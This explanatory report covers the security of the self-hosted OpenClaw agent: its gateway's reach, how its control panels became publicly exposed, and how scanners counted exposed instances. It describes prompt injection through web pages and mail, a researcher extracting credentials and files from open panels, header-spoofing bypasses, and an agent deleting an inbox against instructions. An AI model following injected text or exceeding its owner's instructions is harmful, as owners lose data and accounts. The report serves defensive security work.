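# Isolating autonomous AI agents on separate machines, and how exposed agents leak data

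## What an autonomous agent can reach, and what isolation is meant to limit

An autonomous AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, such as running commands on a computer, reading and writing files, opening web pages, and sending messages. A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent makes most of those decisions itself. To be useful, it needs access to things its owner cares about, such as a mailbox or a folder of contracts, and whoever gains control of the agent gains that access too. Isolation limits this access in advance, which reduces the damage if the agent is fooled but doesn't make it harder to fool. The owner gives the agent a separate machine, accounts that only it uses, and no more data than the job requires.

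### OpenClaw

OpenClaw made this a problem for ordinary computer owners. It is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own hardware and talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, and the project became known as Clawdbot. It was renamed Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and became OpenClaw three days later. The old names are still useful for finding installed copies, and the queries Microsoft published for finding the software on company machines include all three names.

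The renaming came during the project's weeks of fastest growth. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* reports more than 85,000 stars after about a week on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200,000 in late February, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 330,000 a few months later. A star is a user's bookmark, so these figures measure attention, not installations. In mid-2026, OpenClaw claimed 4.5 million new agents every week but gave no method of counting them.

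Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that the project would continue in a foundation with OpenAI's support. That foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff and OpenAI among its major donors, and according to OpenClaw, Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to installation, memory, security and collaboration in version 2.0, which came out on 30 August. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* added full backups in October. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a retrospective by an early user, names rival agents from Google, Perplexity, Meta and OpenAI, and products that Xiaomi and LG built directly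 on OpenClaw. Rivals that run on their makers' servers divide the risk differently, but products built on OpenClaw's code start from its structure.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an owner on a train asks her agent over WhatsApp to find the signed lease on her computer and email it to the landlord.

The message first reaches the gateway, the long-running process that connects the model, the tools, the stored credentials and the messaging accounts. (A credential is a password, API key or access token that lets its holder act on an account.) In OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each machine has one gateway, which holds every messaging account. The control panel, a web page where the owner configures the gateway and talks to the agent, connects to the same process. By default the gateway listens on port 18789 at the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine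 can reach. Because the software treats loopback connections as trusted, the gateway can automatically approve a new device that connects this way. The owner must explicitly approve a device on any other network address.

Her WhatsApp message still gets in because the gateway keeps its own connection open to WhatsApp's service. The login for that connection is a file under `~/.openclaw`, a folder in the owner's home directory that can also hold Telegram, Discord and Slack tokens, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*. Whoever controls the gateway can therefore reach the messaging accounts before any model has processed the message. The next step is a check on the sender. Most channels send an unknown person a pairing code and don't process the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

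Next, before the agent takes any action, the gateway prepares the call to the model. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, it looks up the conversation, loads the agent's skills (add-ons made of written instructions and often code), selects a model and fetches the login for it. An intruder could use that login to run up a bill with the model provider. The gateway also joins the base instructions, the skill texts and the agent's standing notes about its owner into one long prompt. Unless the owner runs a local model, those notes then leave her machine for the provider's servers.

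The model's reply is a tool call, in this case a command that searches the disk for the lease. The gateway checks that the call has the right form and runs it. On a default single-owner installation, nobody checks whether the command is a good idea. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* confirms that commands on the host run without approval prompts, and describes this as a deliberate choice for convenience. The software offers a sandbox for tool calls, but the owner has to switch it on. Ying and colleagues point out that without it, the agent has the same disk access as the user who started it. The agent can reach the lease, but also the tax returns and the SSH keys that open other machines. If the owner has paired her phone with the gateway, the agent may also be able to reach the phone's camera and location.

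An agent can also reach the gateway's own credentials, which are stored in ordinary files. OpenClaw warns that an agent can read any plaintext credential in a file it can inspect, including OpenClaw's main configuration file. Owners can replace plaintext credentials with protected references one at a time, but this reduces the danger only once they have replaced every supported credential, because any left in plaintext are still readable.

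The search result goes back to the model, which then calls the mail account to send the landlord his lease. The gateway saves the transcript in a database on disk, including any pasted passwords, file contents and command output. OpenClaw redacts logs and transcripts automatically, but the same page of its documentation still warns about secrets in transcripts and says that any process or user with access to the disk can read them. Lasting facts go into memory, which OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes as plain text files in the agent's working folder. The gateway loads one of these files, `MEMORY.md`, at the start of a session, so a sentence added to it today can influence the agent next week. Newer versions record where memory entries came from and leave out files with an untrusted origin, which reduces this risk for the writes that the software tracks.

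The job needed one document and one mail account, but the agent could also reach every messaging account, the model key, the owner's notes, her whole home directory and the records of earlier conversations. If she runs several agents on the gateway, an unsandboxed one can by default also read the others' transcripts.

### Why the agent has its owner's rights

None of this requires a bug, because an operating system decides what a program may do by looking at the user account it runs under. If the owner may delete a folder, so may a command that her agent issues under her account, and the system cannot detect that she never asked for it. A mail provider cannot detect this either, because it receives a valid token and a well-formed request. As Microsoft puts it, the agent software "inherits the trust (and risk) of the machine and the identities it can use".

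Microsoft divides the security boundary into identity, execution and persistence. Identity covers the tokens the agent uses to access mail, code repositories and cloud accounts. Execution covers the tools that change something, such as the command line, file access and outgoing messages. Persistence covers whatever carries over from one run to the next, including scheduled tasks, configuration and, in OpenClaw's case, memory files.

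The division is useful because fixing one part doesn't fix the others. Suppose an attacker has controlled the lease-finding agent for an afternoon. Wiping the machine stops any code running on it and removes the scheduled tasks, but a mail token that the attacker copied will work from anywhere until somebody revokes it. Revoking the token doesn't remove an instruction that the attacker left in the agent's memory. All of these need fixing, and the owner of a self-hosted agent has to do it herself because no provider manages the host, the add-ons or the updates.

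In security, the blast radius is everything an attacker or a malfunctioning agent can read, change or spend after one compromise. Ying and colleagues describe a malfunctioning agent that deleted a user's entire inbox with no attacker involved. The conversation had grown too long for the model, so the software compressed it and dropped the user's instruction not to delete any emails. An instruction to the model is therefore a weak limit on the blast radius. A mail token without permission to delete would have prevented the loss, no matter how much of its context the model had lost.

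The common tools for shrinking the execution part differ in how much they share with the rest of the computer. A container is a group of processes that the system keeps apart from the others, though they all use the same kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses few resources and is quick to discard, but a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a layer of software called a hypervisor separates it from the real one. A program that takes over the inner kernel must still get past the hypervisor. A second physical machine shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with the first, though it may well be on the same home network.

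All of these isolation methods limit execution, and they limit persistence where the agent's state is stored on the disk. They don't limit identity, meaning the accounts the agent can use. An agent logged in to its owner's main mailbox can still read and send all her mail, even from a flawless virtual machine. Microsoft therefore advises using dedicated accounts and non-sensitive data along with a separate machine.

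The OpenClaw project takes much the same view of the risk as Microsoft, so the concern doesn't come only from a company that sells security products and recommends many of them in its post. OpenClaw tells owners to assume that others can manipulate the model and to design for a limited blast radius. The two don't really dispute the mechanism, but they disagree about the default. OpenClaw accepts unprompted commands to keep the experience smooth, while Microsoft considers the software unfit for a standard workstation.

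### Who can reach the agent, and what can the agent reach?

In OpenClaw's threat model, the first decision is who can talk to the agent and the second is where it can act. For any installation, the questions to ask are who can reach the agent and what it can reach. People tend to combine them by asking whether a setup is "safe", and then a good answer to one hides a bad answer to the other.

A laptop at home is well protected from strangers on the internet. The household router ordinarily drops unsolicited incoming connections, and the agent's gateway listens on loopback, so a stranger would have to get past both to reach the control panel. But the laptop is a very poor choice for limiting what the agent itself can reach, because it holds the family photos, saved browser logins and bank statements, and may be connected to an employer's network.

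An agent that should answer at any hour needs a computer that stays on, so freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* suggests a laptop for testing and a rented server or an old desktop for permanent use. A small rented server is a virtual machine in a company's data centre. It starts empty, so an intruder finds only what the owner has put there for the agent. But it usually has a public address and no home router in front of it, so anyone on the internet can try to connect. If the gateway listens on that address, they can reach the control panel directly. In early 2026, scans found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations reachable from the public internet.

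Either answer can change without the other. If the owner of the laptop opens a public tunnel to her control panel so that she can use it from work, the machine holds the same private data as before, but strangers can now try to get into the panel. If the owner of the server keeps the gateway on loopback and connects through SSH, an encrypted login to the machine, strangers can't load his control panel, and the computer is nearly empty. If he then signs the agent in to his main email account, no network setting changes and a scan of his server would look the same as before, but the blast radius now includes ten years of correspondence and, through password resets, many of his other accounts.

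Moving an agent into a container to protect the host's files may also let more people connect to the agent. An ordinary OpenClaw installation listens on loopback, but the project's container images listen more widely by default, and OpenClaw tells owners to add authentication.

An attacker can reach an agent without connecting to its gateway, because the agent also reads outside content. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that content, and the agent follows them as if its owner had given them. In the simplest case Wang and colleagues describe, an agent asked to summarise a web page encounters hidden instructions to disclose what it knows. It follows them because the model receives the page and the owner's request as one stream of text. The router doesn't stop this attack because the agent requests the page itself, and routers allow outgoing connections.

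No stranger can open a connection to the laptop, but anyone who knows the owner's email address can put text in front of an agent that reads her mail. According to OpenClaw's documentation, most failures are simple cases of "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Pairing codes and allow-lists of senders reduce the number of people who can give the agent orders directly. They do little about hostile text in a web page or forwarded attachment, because the trusted owner is the one who asked the agent to read it. For an agent that reads mail or browses the web, the answer to the first question is therefore never "only me", and the owner has to answer the second on the assumption that hostile text will get through.

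## How a private control panel becomes public, and what it gives away

An attacker who can use the control panel can give the agent orders directly, without hidden instructions. By default, only the owner's machine can load the panel. It becomes public when she changes a setting so that she can use it from elsewhere, which also lets in other people, or when she follows an installation recipe that includes the change.

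An instance is exposed if it answers connections from the public internet, even if it then asks for a token. It is open if a stranger can use it without valid credentials. Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported in *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) that most of the instances it could reach at the end of January 2026 asked for a token.

### How a panel comes to answer strangers

A program that waits for connections listens on an address and a port, which is a numbered entry point at that address. Most computers have several addresses. Besides loopback (127.0.0.1), a laptop has one on the home network, such as 192.168.1.20, and a rented server usually has a public one. If the gateway listens on 0.0.0.0 instead of 127.0.0.1, it receives connections to every address the machine has. In OpenClaw, the owner chooses the address with the `gateway.bind` setting, where `lan` means 0.0.0.0.

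The name LAN, short for local area network, is misleading on a rented server. In a house, the setting works roughly as the name suggests, since other devices there can load the panel and the router keeps out everyone else. On a server, the same setting exposes the panel to the whole internet unless a firewall blocks the port. If the firewall blocks the owner too, she may open port 18789 to everyone, when she only needed to open it to her own address. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* recommends a narrow list of permitted source addresses for this reason.

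Containers make this harder, because each container normally has its own loopback. A gateway that listens on 127.0.0.1 inside a container can't receive connections from the host or the internet. Docker, a widely used container program, can publish a port, which means it forwards connections from a port on the host into the container. But these connections arrive on the container's ordinary network interface, so a gateway on loopback never receives them. In *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, Koc gives owners two options. They can let the container share the host's network, or they can switch the gateway to `lan` and set a token or password.

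With the panel set to `lan` inside the container, whether it can be reached from the internet depends on which of the host's addresses Docker publishes the port on. The usual short form of the command, `-p 18789:18789`, publishes it on all of them, so an owner who only wanted to open the panel in a browser on the same computer also exposes it to anyone who can reach the host.

The host's firewall may not block outside connections to the panel. Many Linux servers use a firewall called UFW, whose ordinary rules cover traffic addressed to the host itself. Docker forwards traffic for a published port into the container, so different rules apply to it. An owner can therefore set UFW to block incoming connections and still have a public panel. OpenClaw advises owners to put their restrictions in the rule set that Docker checks before its own, add matching rules for IPv6, and then scan the server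 from outside. It also warns against specifying a network interface by name, because the names vary between server images and a rule with the wrong name blocks nothing.

Some owners don't make these choices themselves. A recipe from E2B, a company that rents out machines for running agents, starts the gateway with `lan` and sets a token, but it also turns off the check on which devices may connect. If the owner doesn't supply a token, the recipe uses `my-gateway-token`, which anyone can read in the instructions. Current versions of OpenClaw ignore the option that turned off the device check and won't start with published example tokens.

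### How a reverse proxy made strangers look local

A panel can also become public through a reverse proxy while the gateway is still on loopback. A reverse proxy is a web server, such as nginx or Caddy, that accepts visitors' connections and passes their requests to a program behind it. Owners use one to get an encrypted connection and a domain name. Tunnel services such as Cloudflare Tunnel and ngrok do much the same from behind a home router, without an open port. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) traces the January 2026 exposures to this arrangement combined with OpenClaw's trust in local connections.

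Suppose the owner of a rented server leaves the gateway listening on 127.0.0.1 and runs nginx on the same server. When a visitor at 203.0.113.10 opens the site, nginx accepts the connection, opens a second one to port 18789 on 127.0.0.1, and forwards the request over it. It normally adds an `X-Forwarded-For` header containing the visitor's address.

The request therefore reaches the gateway with two addresses, 127.0.0.1 for the connection and 203.0.113.10 in the header. The early code ignored the header unless the owner had listed the proxy in the `gateway.trustedProxies` setting. That was sensible, because any visitor can write a header. But the code then used the connection's address instead and classified the visitor as local. If the owner hadn't filled in the setting, OpenClaw gave every visitor the trust meant for programs on the owner's own machine.

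Jamieson O'Reilly, the security researcher who documented the exposed panels, also wrote the fix. In *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, O'Reilly and Steinberger (2026) describe the consequences as a possible authentication bypass and the automatic approval of new devices. Their change of 26 January makes the gateway treat a connection as non-local if it carries a forwarding header from a proxy the owner hasn't listed. If the owner hasn't set up authentication either, the gateway refuses the connection. OpenClaw's bundled security audit also gained a warning for owners who keep the panel on loopback and have listed no proxies.

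The fix relied on the header being present. A forwarder that passes on raw network traffic adds no header, so its visitors would still have looked local.

Other parts of the software had similar mistakes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes one in the code that receives messages from BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. That code treated any request from loopback as authenticated, so an outsider could send fake messages through a proxy without knowing the password. An agent that acts on messages might follow instructions in them.

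Visitors could sometimes forge their address even when the owner had listed the proxy. Some proxies keep whatever `X-Forwarded-For` value the visitor sends and add the real address after it. If the visitor writes 127.0.0.1 into the header, the gateway receives "127.0.0.1, 203.0.113.10". According to OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph*, OpenClaw used the left-most value, which the visitor controls, until version 2026.2.21. GCVE's *OpenClaw* records another fix in 2026.3.22, for forged loopback addresses in the same headers. OpenClaw tells owners to have the proxy overwrite the header, which removes the visitor's text.

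The current rule is stricter than O'Reilly's repair. The gateway rejects requests from a proxy on the same machine if the proxy sends forwarding headers and the owner hasn't listed it, even if she has set a token. The only exception is incoming messages from services that have their own signature or password checks. The owner therefore sees the proxy fail on the day she installs it, which is much better than a proxy that works but also gives everyone else access.

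### Which address OpenClaw listens on by default

Published accounts differ on how far owners are responsible for this. Censys says the software listens only locally by default. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on research by the security company SecurityScorecard, says it listens on every network interface by default, and Techzine gives the address as 0.0.0.0:18789. By Censys's account, someone had to change the default setup before a panel became public, whereas the other account implies that installing the software on a server was enough.

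Censys is right about installations without a container. The audit code that O'Reilly and Steinberger edited in January already treated a missing `gateway.bind` setting as loopback. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), which checks SecurityScorecard's claims against the source code of version 2026.2.6-3, finds the same default in the code that starts the gateway. OpenClaw's current documentation still lists loopback as the default for regular hosts.

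SecurityScorecard's description fits an installation through Docker Compose, a tool that starts containers from a prepared file. The same check of the code confirms that the project's Compose file used the `lan` setting. This confirmation is stronger evidence because the review is sympathetic to the project and rejects all 59 outside vulnerability claims it has counted across several audits. The project's setup script also uses `lan` today. According to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage*, it does so to let a browser on the host reach the panel through the published port.

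The default listening address of the container image, when run without Compose or the setup script, has changed. According to Koc's note, from around March 2026, the image starts on loopback. According to OpenClaw's current page on network exposure, the gateway detects when it is running in a container and listens on 0.0.0.0 unless the owner has chosen an address. The change probably came before the middle of May, because version 2026.5.10-beta.5 extended the container defaults to machines at the hosting company Fly, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* still gives loopback as the default inside Docker, but this looks out of date, since the network exposure page describes the detection in detail and the release notes are consistent with it. Owners can set the address explicitly to avoid relying on the default.

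| Installation method | Version or date | Default listening address |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary installation on a computer or server | January 2026 to the present | 127.0.0.1 |
| Docker Compose or the project's setup script | 2026.2.6-3 and current documentation | 0.0.0.0 inside the container, with a published port |
| Container image on its own | Around March 2026 | 127.0.0.1 inside the container |
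| Container image on its own | Current documentation, probably since spring 2026 | 0.0.0.0 inside the container, with no port published by the image |

Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenClaw Security* (2026) says that older versions listened on 0.0.0.0 by default and that versions from 2026.4 onwards listen on loopback, which would reconcile the two accounts. The code from January and February contradicts this for ordinary installations. For the container image on its own, the default changed from loopback to 0.0.0.0.

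Authentication changed more than the listening address did. Before 26 January, the startup check for a gateway listening beyond loopback only tested whether the owner had turned authentication off. Since then it has required a token or password, so choosing token mode without setting a token is no longer enough. The setup script now generates a token during installation. A new Docker installation on a rented server can still be exposed to the internet by default, but it shouldn't let anyone in without a token or password. These changes did not protect older installations that were never updated, and 78 per cent of the exposed copies in SecurityScorecard's February data still carried one of the project's two earlier names.

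### What O'Reilly found in January 2026

O'Reilly found the panels with Shodan, a search engine that indexes machines connected to the internet and records the titles of the web pages they serve. Every panel was titled "Clawdbot Control", so a single search listed them. MITRE, the American research organisation that maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates the case to 25 January in its *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) and reports "hundreds" of exposed panels. AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), which summarises O'Reilly's article of that title, and his remarks in Krebs on Security (2026) give the same figure.

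Retellings give more precise figures, but the figures don't agree. HackingPassion reports more than 1,800 exposed panels, eight of them completely open. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 900, many without authentication, and gives a different discovery date, 23 January. The counts may differ partly because of when each search was run, since the number of copies online was multiplying within days. MITRE doesn't record how many panels O'Reilly examined by hand or how many he found open. The figure of eight is plausible, because Constantinescu, writing on 27 January, describes many instances as properly secured and only a few as letting strangers run commands. But neither MITRE nor O'Reilly's remarks in Krebs confirm it, so the most precise count the evidence supports is roughly "a few among hundreds".

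The evidence for what the open panels contained is much better. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* reproduces MITRE's case study as a series of steps. O'Reilly opened the panel's view of the configuration file, which held credentials in plain text. Across several instances he found keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram bot tokens, Slack credentials and device-linking codes for Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Such a code pairs another device with a Signal account. Signal's encryption protects messages on their way between devices, but not from a device that somebody has linked.

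He then used the chat window to ask the agent to print `SOUL.md`, the file with its standing instructions, and it replied with the contents. Printing a file takes a command or a file-reading tool, so the agent had carried out a stranger's request on the machine. MITRE reports that he went on to gain root access, meaning full administrative rights, inside the container.

AppSec Adventures mentions "root access" but not that it was inside a container. Root inside a container doesn't give an intruder control of the host, so the owner's other files may well have been safe. But the container held the gateway's configuration, including all its credentials.

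MITRE is more cautious about the chat histories than some retellings. Constantinescu writes that outsiders could browse full conversation histories in multiple cases. In MITRE's case study, the tokens O'Reilly found gave him access that he could have used to copy entire private conversations and shared files, and to send messages in the owner's name. MITRE doesn't record him doing any of this.

### Announcements on the local network

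The week after O'Reilly's search, the scanning company Modat looked for the software a different way, using multicast DNS (mDNS), the system printers and speakers use to announce themselves to nearby computers. The gateway also used mDNS, so that the owner's phone could find it. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) reports that scans from 26 to 28 January found 1,487 hosts announcing the service. Of these, 88 (about 6 per cent) had a control panel reachable from the internet, though Modat saw the announcement and the panel at the same time on only 66 of them.

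mDNS is supposed to stay on the local network, so an internet scanner shouldn't see it at all. Presumably these machines were answering mDNS queries from outside. Much of the group was on rented servers, mostly at DigitalOcean, where "the local network" often has no household router around it.

An announcement doesn't give anyone access to the machine, but it makes breaking in easier. Modat's examples included the machine's full name and local addresses, the ports for the control panel and SSH logins, and the paths of folders on its disk. A path often contains the owner's username, which leaves an attacker with only the password to guess. Anyone on the same hotel or office Wi-Fi could have collected these details from a laptop even if its control panel was private.

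The great majority of the machines that announced themselves had no reachable panel, which is consistent with the software's default of listening on loopback unless someone changes it. When Modat searched for the panel's web page directly, it found 635 panels. Port 18789 was the most common, but panels also turned up on many other ports, so moving a panel to an unusual port hadn't hidden it. All 635 were exposed, but Modat doesn't report how many asked for a token, so the number that were open without one is unknown.

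OpenClaw has since cut back the announcements. They now start automatically only on Macs, turn off automatically in most containers, and leave out the disk path and SSH port by default.

Modat's most serious finding was that several hosts ran web servers exposing folders that held Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp identity files. Anyone could list the folders' contents and download the files without using the control panel, talking to the agent or logging in.

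### Why one open panel compromises every connected account

The gateway is already logged in to a person's Slack, Telegram and email accounts. Anyone who controls it can use those logins to get the person's messages, without having to break through each service's own login and alarms.

The gateway has no lesser role to give a stranger who gets hold of its shared token or password. OpenClaw describes access with these secrets over its web interface as all-or-nothing, and a request that asks for narrower rights still gets the full set. Current versions also put a terminal in the panel, which is on by default and opens a command line on the host for anyone with administrator rights. O'Reilly had to ask the model to run things for him, and a model may refuse. A terminal runs whatever the intruder types. (OpenClaw refuses to open it for agents whose owners have sandboxed all their sessions.)

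O'Reilly points out in Krebs that an intruder who controls the agent can also deceive its owner by filtering out messages and changing replies before she sees them. A warning from her bank about a strange login might reach her mailbox but never appear in the agent's summary. If she relies on the agent for her mail, she may not check the mailbox herself.

Criminals have reason to hijack even a machine that holds almost no data. In *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, SecurityScorecard expects them to use exposed agents for networks of hijacked computers and for mining cryptocurrency. Both uses need only a processor and an internet connection, which the owner pays for.

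Storing the tokens in plain text makes this exposure worse, because an intruder can copy them and keep using them after the owner has closed the panel and deleted the server. Encryption would only partly help. The gateway needs the real tokens to do its work, so an intruder who controls a running gateway can use the accounts even if the files on disk are encrypted.

Unencrypted files also give access to people who never touched the agent. The open folders Modat found gave away messaging accounts because the files in them were readable. Encrypting the files and keeping the key elsewhere would have protected those accounts. Others are looking for such folders too. Bruneau, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, lists requests in its web logs for `/.clawdbot/moltbot.json` and `/.openclaw/secrets.json`. These requests work whenever an owner has accidentally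 published her home folder.

According to its Docker documentation, OpenClaw still stores login tokens in plain text in its current database. These include refresh tokens, which let the holder obtain new access after the old access expires. The installation also has an encryption key in a separate folder. The key only recovers logins from an older storage format, but an owner who sees it could easily think the database is encrypted. OpenClaw therefore tells owners to treat the whole configuration folder and every backup of it as credentials. An owner who copies that folder to a shared drive before an upgrade gives everyone who can read the drive access to her accounts, even if her panel has only ever listened on loopback.

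## Counting exposed agents: the figure of nearly 18,000 and what it shows

O'Reilly found his panels with one Shodan search, and within days several companies were running similar searches over the whole internet. The figure of nearly 18,000 exposed OpenClaw instances is about right for the start of February 2026, but it doesn't seem to come from Shodan, as a claim that has circulated since suggests. The evidence is also against the claim that these instances were running on primary machines, meaning the computers their owners use every day. That would be the worst combination, because strangers could reach an agent with access to nearly everything its owner has.

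### How scanners find an instance

Shodan, Censys and Hunt.io work in much the same way. Their scanners try to connect to public internet addresses on many ports. If a web server answers, the scanner requests a page and stores the reply, including the page's title and text, the headers (lines that the server sends before the page) and any encryption certificate. As the Japanese news site Mynavi explains, anyone who knows a distinctive feature of a program's reply can then search the stored replies for every host that has it.

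Researchers call a feature that identifies a program a fingerprint. OpenClaw's easiest fingerprint is the title of its control panel, which has had three versions because the project changed names. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) tries several fingerprints on the same database and shows how much a count depends on the search. A search for the three titles on all ports returned 17,590 results. The other searches covered only port 18789 and the browser-control port, 18791. They found 8,260 instances by their headers, 6,801 by exact copies of known versions of the page, and 189 by their certificates, since few owners had set up encryption on those ports.

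Most of the gap between 17,590 and 8,260 comes from panels on ports other than 18789, OpenClaw's default. The title search found 8,258 panels on that port, almost exactly as many as the header search. About half the panels were on ports 80 and 443, the standard ports for websites, which Hunt.io takes as a sign of reverse proxies. A scanner that checks only the default port therefore misses about half the panels. Searching for exact copies of the page misses more, because the page changes between versions and the search finds only versions the researchers have already collected.

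### What a match proves

A title match proves that something at that address and port returned a page with OpenClaw's title when the scanner connected. Usually this is a running gateway, but it can be a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to record attacks. Modat found one honeypot with 25 open ports among its matches.

A match also isn't necessarily a separate machine. One server can show the panel directly on port 18789 and again through nginx on port 443, and Hunt.io's published query would return two results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address. If the same ratio held for Hunt.io's 17,590 matches, they would come from about 12,500 addresses.

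Hunt.io's count is more reliable than its interpretation. Clawdbot and Moltbot are successive names for one program, but Hunt.io treats them as forks, meaning separate projects built from the same code. It suggests that Clawdbot may be the best maintained because 68.9 per cent of the panels had its title, but the owners of those panels were running an old version. Hunt.io also calls all the instances vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in older versions, although a title search doesn't test for it. Neither mistake changes the number of matching titles, and others with access to the database can repeat the search because Hunt.io published its query.

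### Where "nearly 18,000" comes from

Nobody appears to have published a Shodan search that returned nearly 18,000 results. The published Shodan counts are well below or well above that figure. O'Reilly's January search found far fewer panels, and Mynavi reported 4,765 instances on 12 February. *OpenClaw’s 85,000 GitHub Stars Hide a Security Nightmare, Researchers Warn* gives 28,598, apparently from a search by Shodan's own label for the software rather than by page title.

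The closest match is Hunt.io's post of 3 February, which gives 17,470 to 17,590 depending on the query, but these results come from the company's own scans rather than Shodan. A day later Gen (2026), the company that owns Norton antivirus, announced "more than 18,000" exposed instances in a press release but did not explain how it counted them. Either figure could have become "nearly 18,000 on Shodan" when repeated, because Shodan is the best-known search engine of this kind, but this is a guess.

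People were sharing information about OpenClaw's spread without checking it. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a post for the security company Bitsight, Cruz describes a popular map that was said to show OpenClaw installations around the world but actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

Even so, 18,000 is a reasonable figure for that week. Censys had found 21,639 instances on 31 January with its own scans and a similar title search. The difference between the two companies' counts is somewhat larger than it looks, because the Censys query left out the newest title, "OpenClaw Control", which accounted for 8.8 per cent of Hunt.io's panels. But the companies scanned separately and still got similar totals, which is much better evidence than either figure alone.

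### Whether the exposed agents ran on primary machines

Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses to find out what kind of network each belonged to. Hosting or cloud companies operated 98.6 per cent of them. The other 36 were on ordinary connections, 20 from internet providers and 16 on business lines. DigitalOcean, Alibaba and Tencent together accounted for about 74 per cent of the sample.

If these panels had been running on people's everyday computers, most of the addresses should have belonged to home and office internet providers. Very few people use a server rented from DigitalOcean as their main computer, so the claim about primary machines is wrong for nearly all of the instances in Hunt.io's sample.

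Hunt.io doesn't explain how it chose the 2,500 addresses in its sample, so they may not be typical of the rest. But other searches had similar results. Modat found most of its panels at large cloud providers, and Breached.company found an early set concentrated at Hetzner and DigitalOcean, which rent out cheap servers. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu hosted about half of the instances at the end of March.

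Tunnels could also make some home computers look like hosted servers. If an owner publishes her laptop's panel through Cloudflare Tunnel, visitors connect to a Cloudflare address, so a lookup would place the laptop on a hosting network. Censys mentions reports that many owners used these tunnels but knows of no reliable count. Tunnels can't account for Hunt.io's result, because DigitalOcean, Alibaba and Tencent mainly rent out servers, and their share is far too large.

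There were exceptions. CyberDesserts describes an exposed instance in Malaysia on a Synology storage device, which families and small offices use to store shared files. Cruz traced some addresses to organisations in healthcare, finance, insurance and government, and suspects that agents were running inside their corporate networks.

The idea that the exposed agents ran on primary machines may come from loose wording. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* describes the exposed hosts as "often personal workstations or cloud instances" but doesn't give the share of each. BeyondMachines' *Clawdbot Security Issues* reports more than 1,000 exposed servers and also relays experts' advice against running agents on primary machines, which a hurried reader could combine into a finding that the exposed servers were primary machines.

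A scanner finds only machines that answer connections from the internet, and a laptop at home normally doesn't, so Hunt.io's lookup is not evidence of where most people run their agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people run OpenClaw on laptops and 150 of them make the panel public, while 20,000 people run it on rented servers and 12,000 of them make it public. A scan would find 12,150 panels, about 99 per cent of them at hosting companies, even though five out of six agents were on laptops.

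Counting the agents on laptops requires software running on those laptops. Gen, which makes Norton, reports that thousands of its customers run OpenClaw. Norton is a consumer product, so many of them probably run it on personal computers, although Gen doesn't publish an exact number. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes a similar method for companies, in which software on each computer lists the installed packages. Both methods find agents whose panels listen only on loopback. Running an agent on a primary machine may well be common, but internet-wide counts miss most of those agents.

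The type of network is also a poor guide to what an agent can reach. A scan doesn't show which accounts the agent uses, so it can't establish whose data the agent could leak. CyberDesserts found database programs on thousands of the hosts running OpenClaw, but couldn't tell whether the databases held real records or test data. Finding out would mean getting into other people's computers and reading their files. Cruz extracted an API key through the chat window, but only on Bitsight's own installation.

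### Why the counts don't form a trend

Later counts were much higher than 18,000. The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reported that SecurityScorecard's total had passed 135,000 in February. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) gives a Censys count of 85,478 panels for 7 April. The latest figure, also from Censys, is over 54,000 and comes from ClawBeat's machine-written summary (2026) of a 13 October Axios article with the same title, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026).

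| Date | Count | What was counted | Method | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Instances | Two page titles | Censys |
| 3 February (published) | 17,470 to 17,590 | Search results, possibly several per server | Three page titles, all ports | Hunt.io |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Different instances seen at least once | Daily scan of port 18789 | Bitsight, in Cruz |
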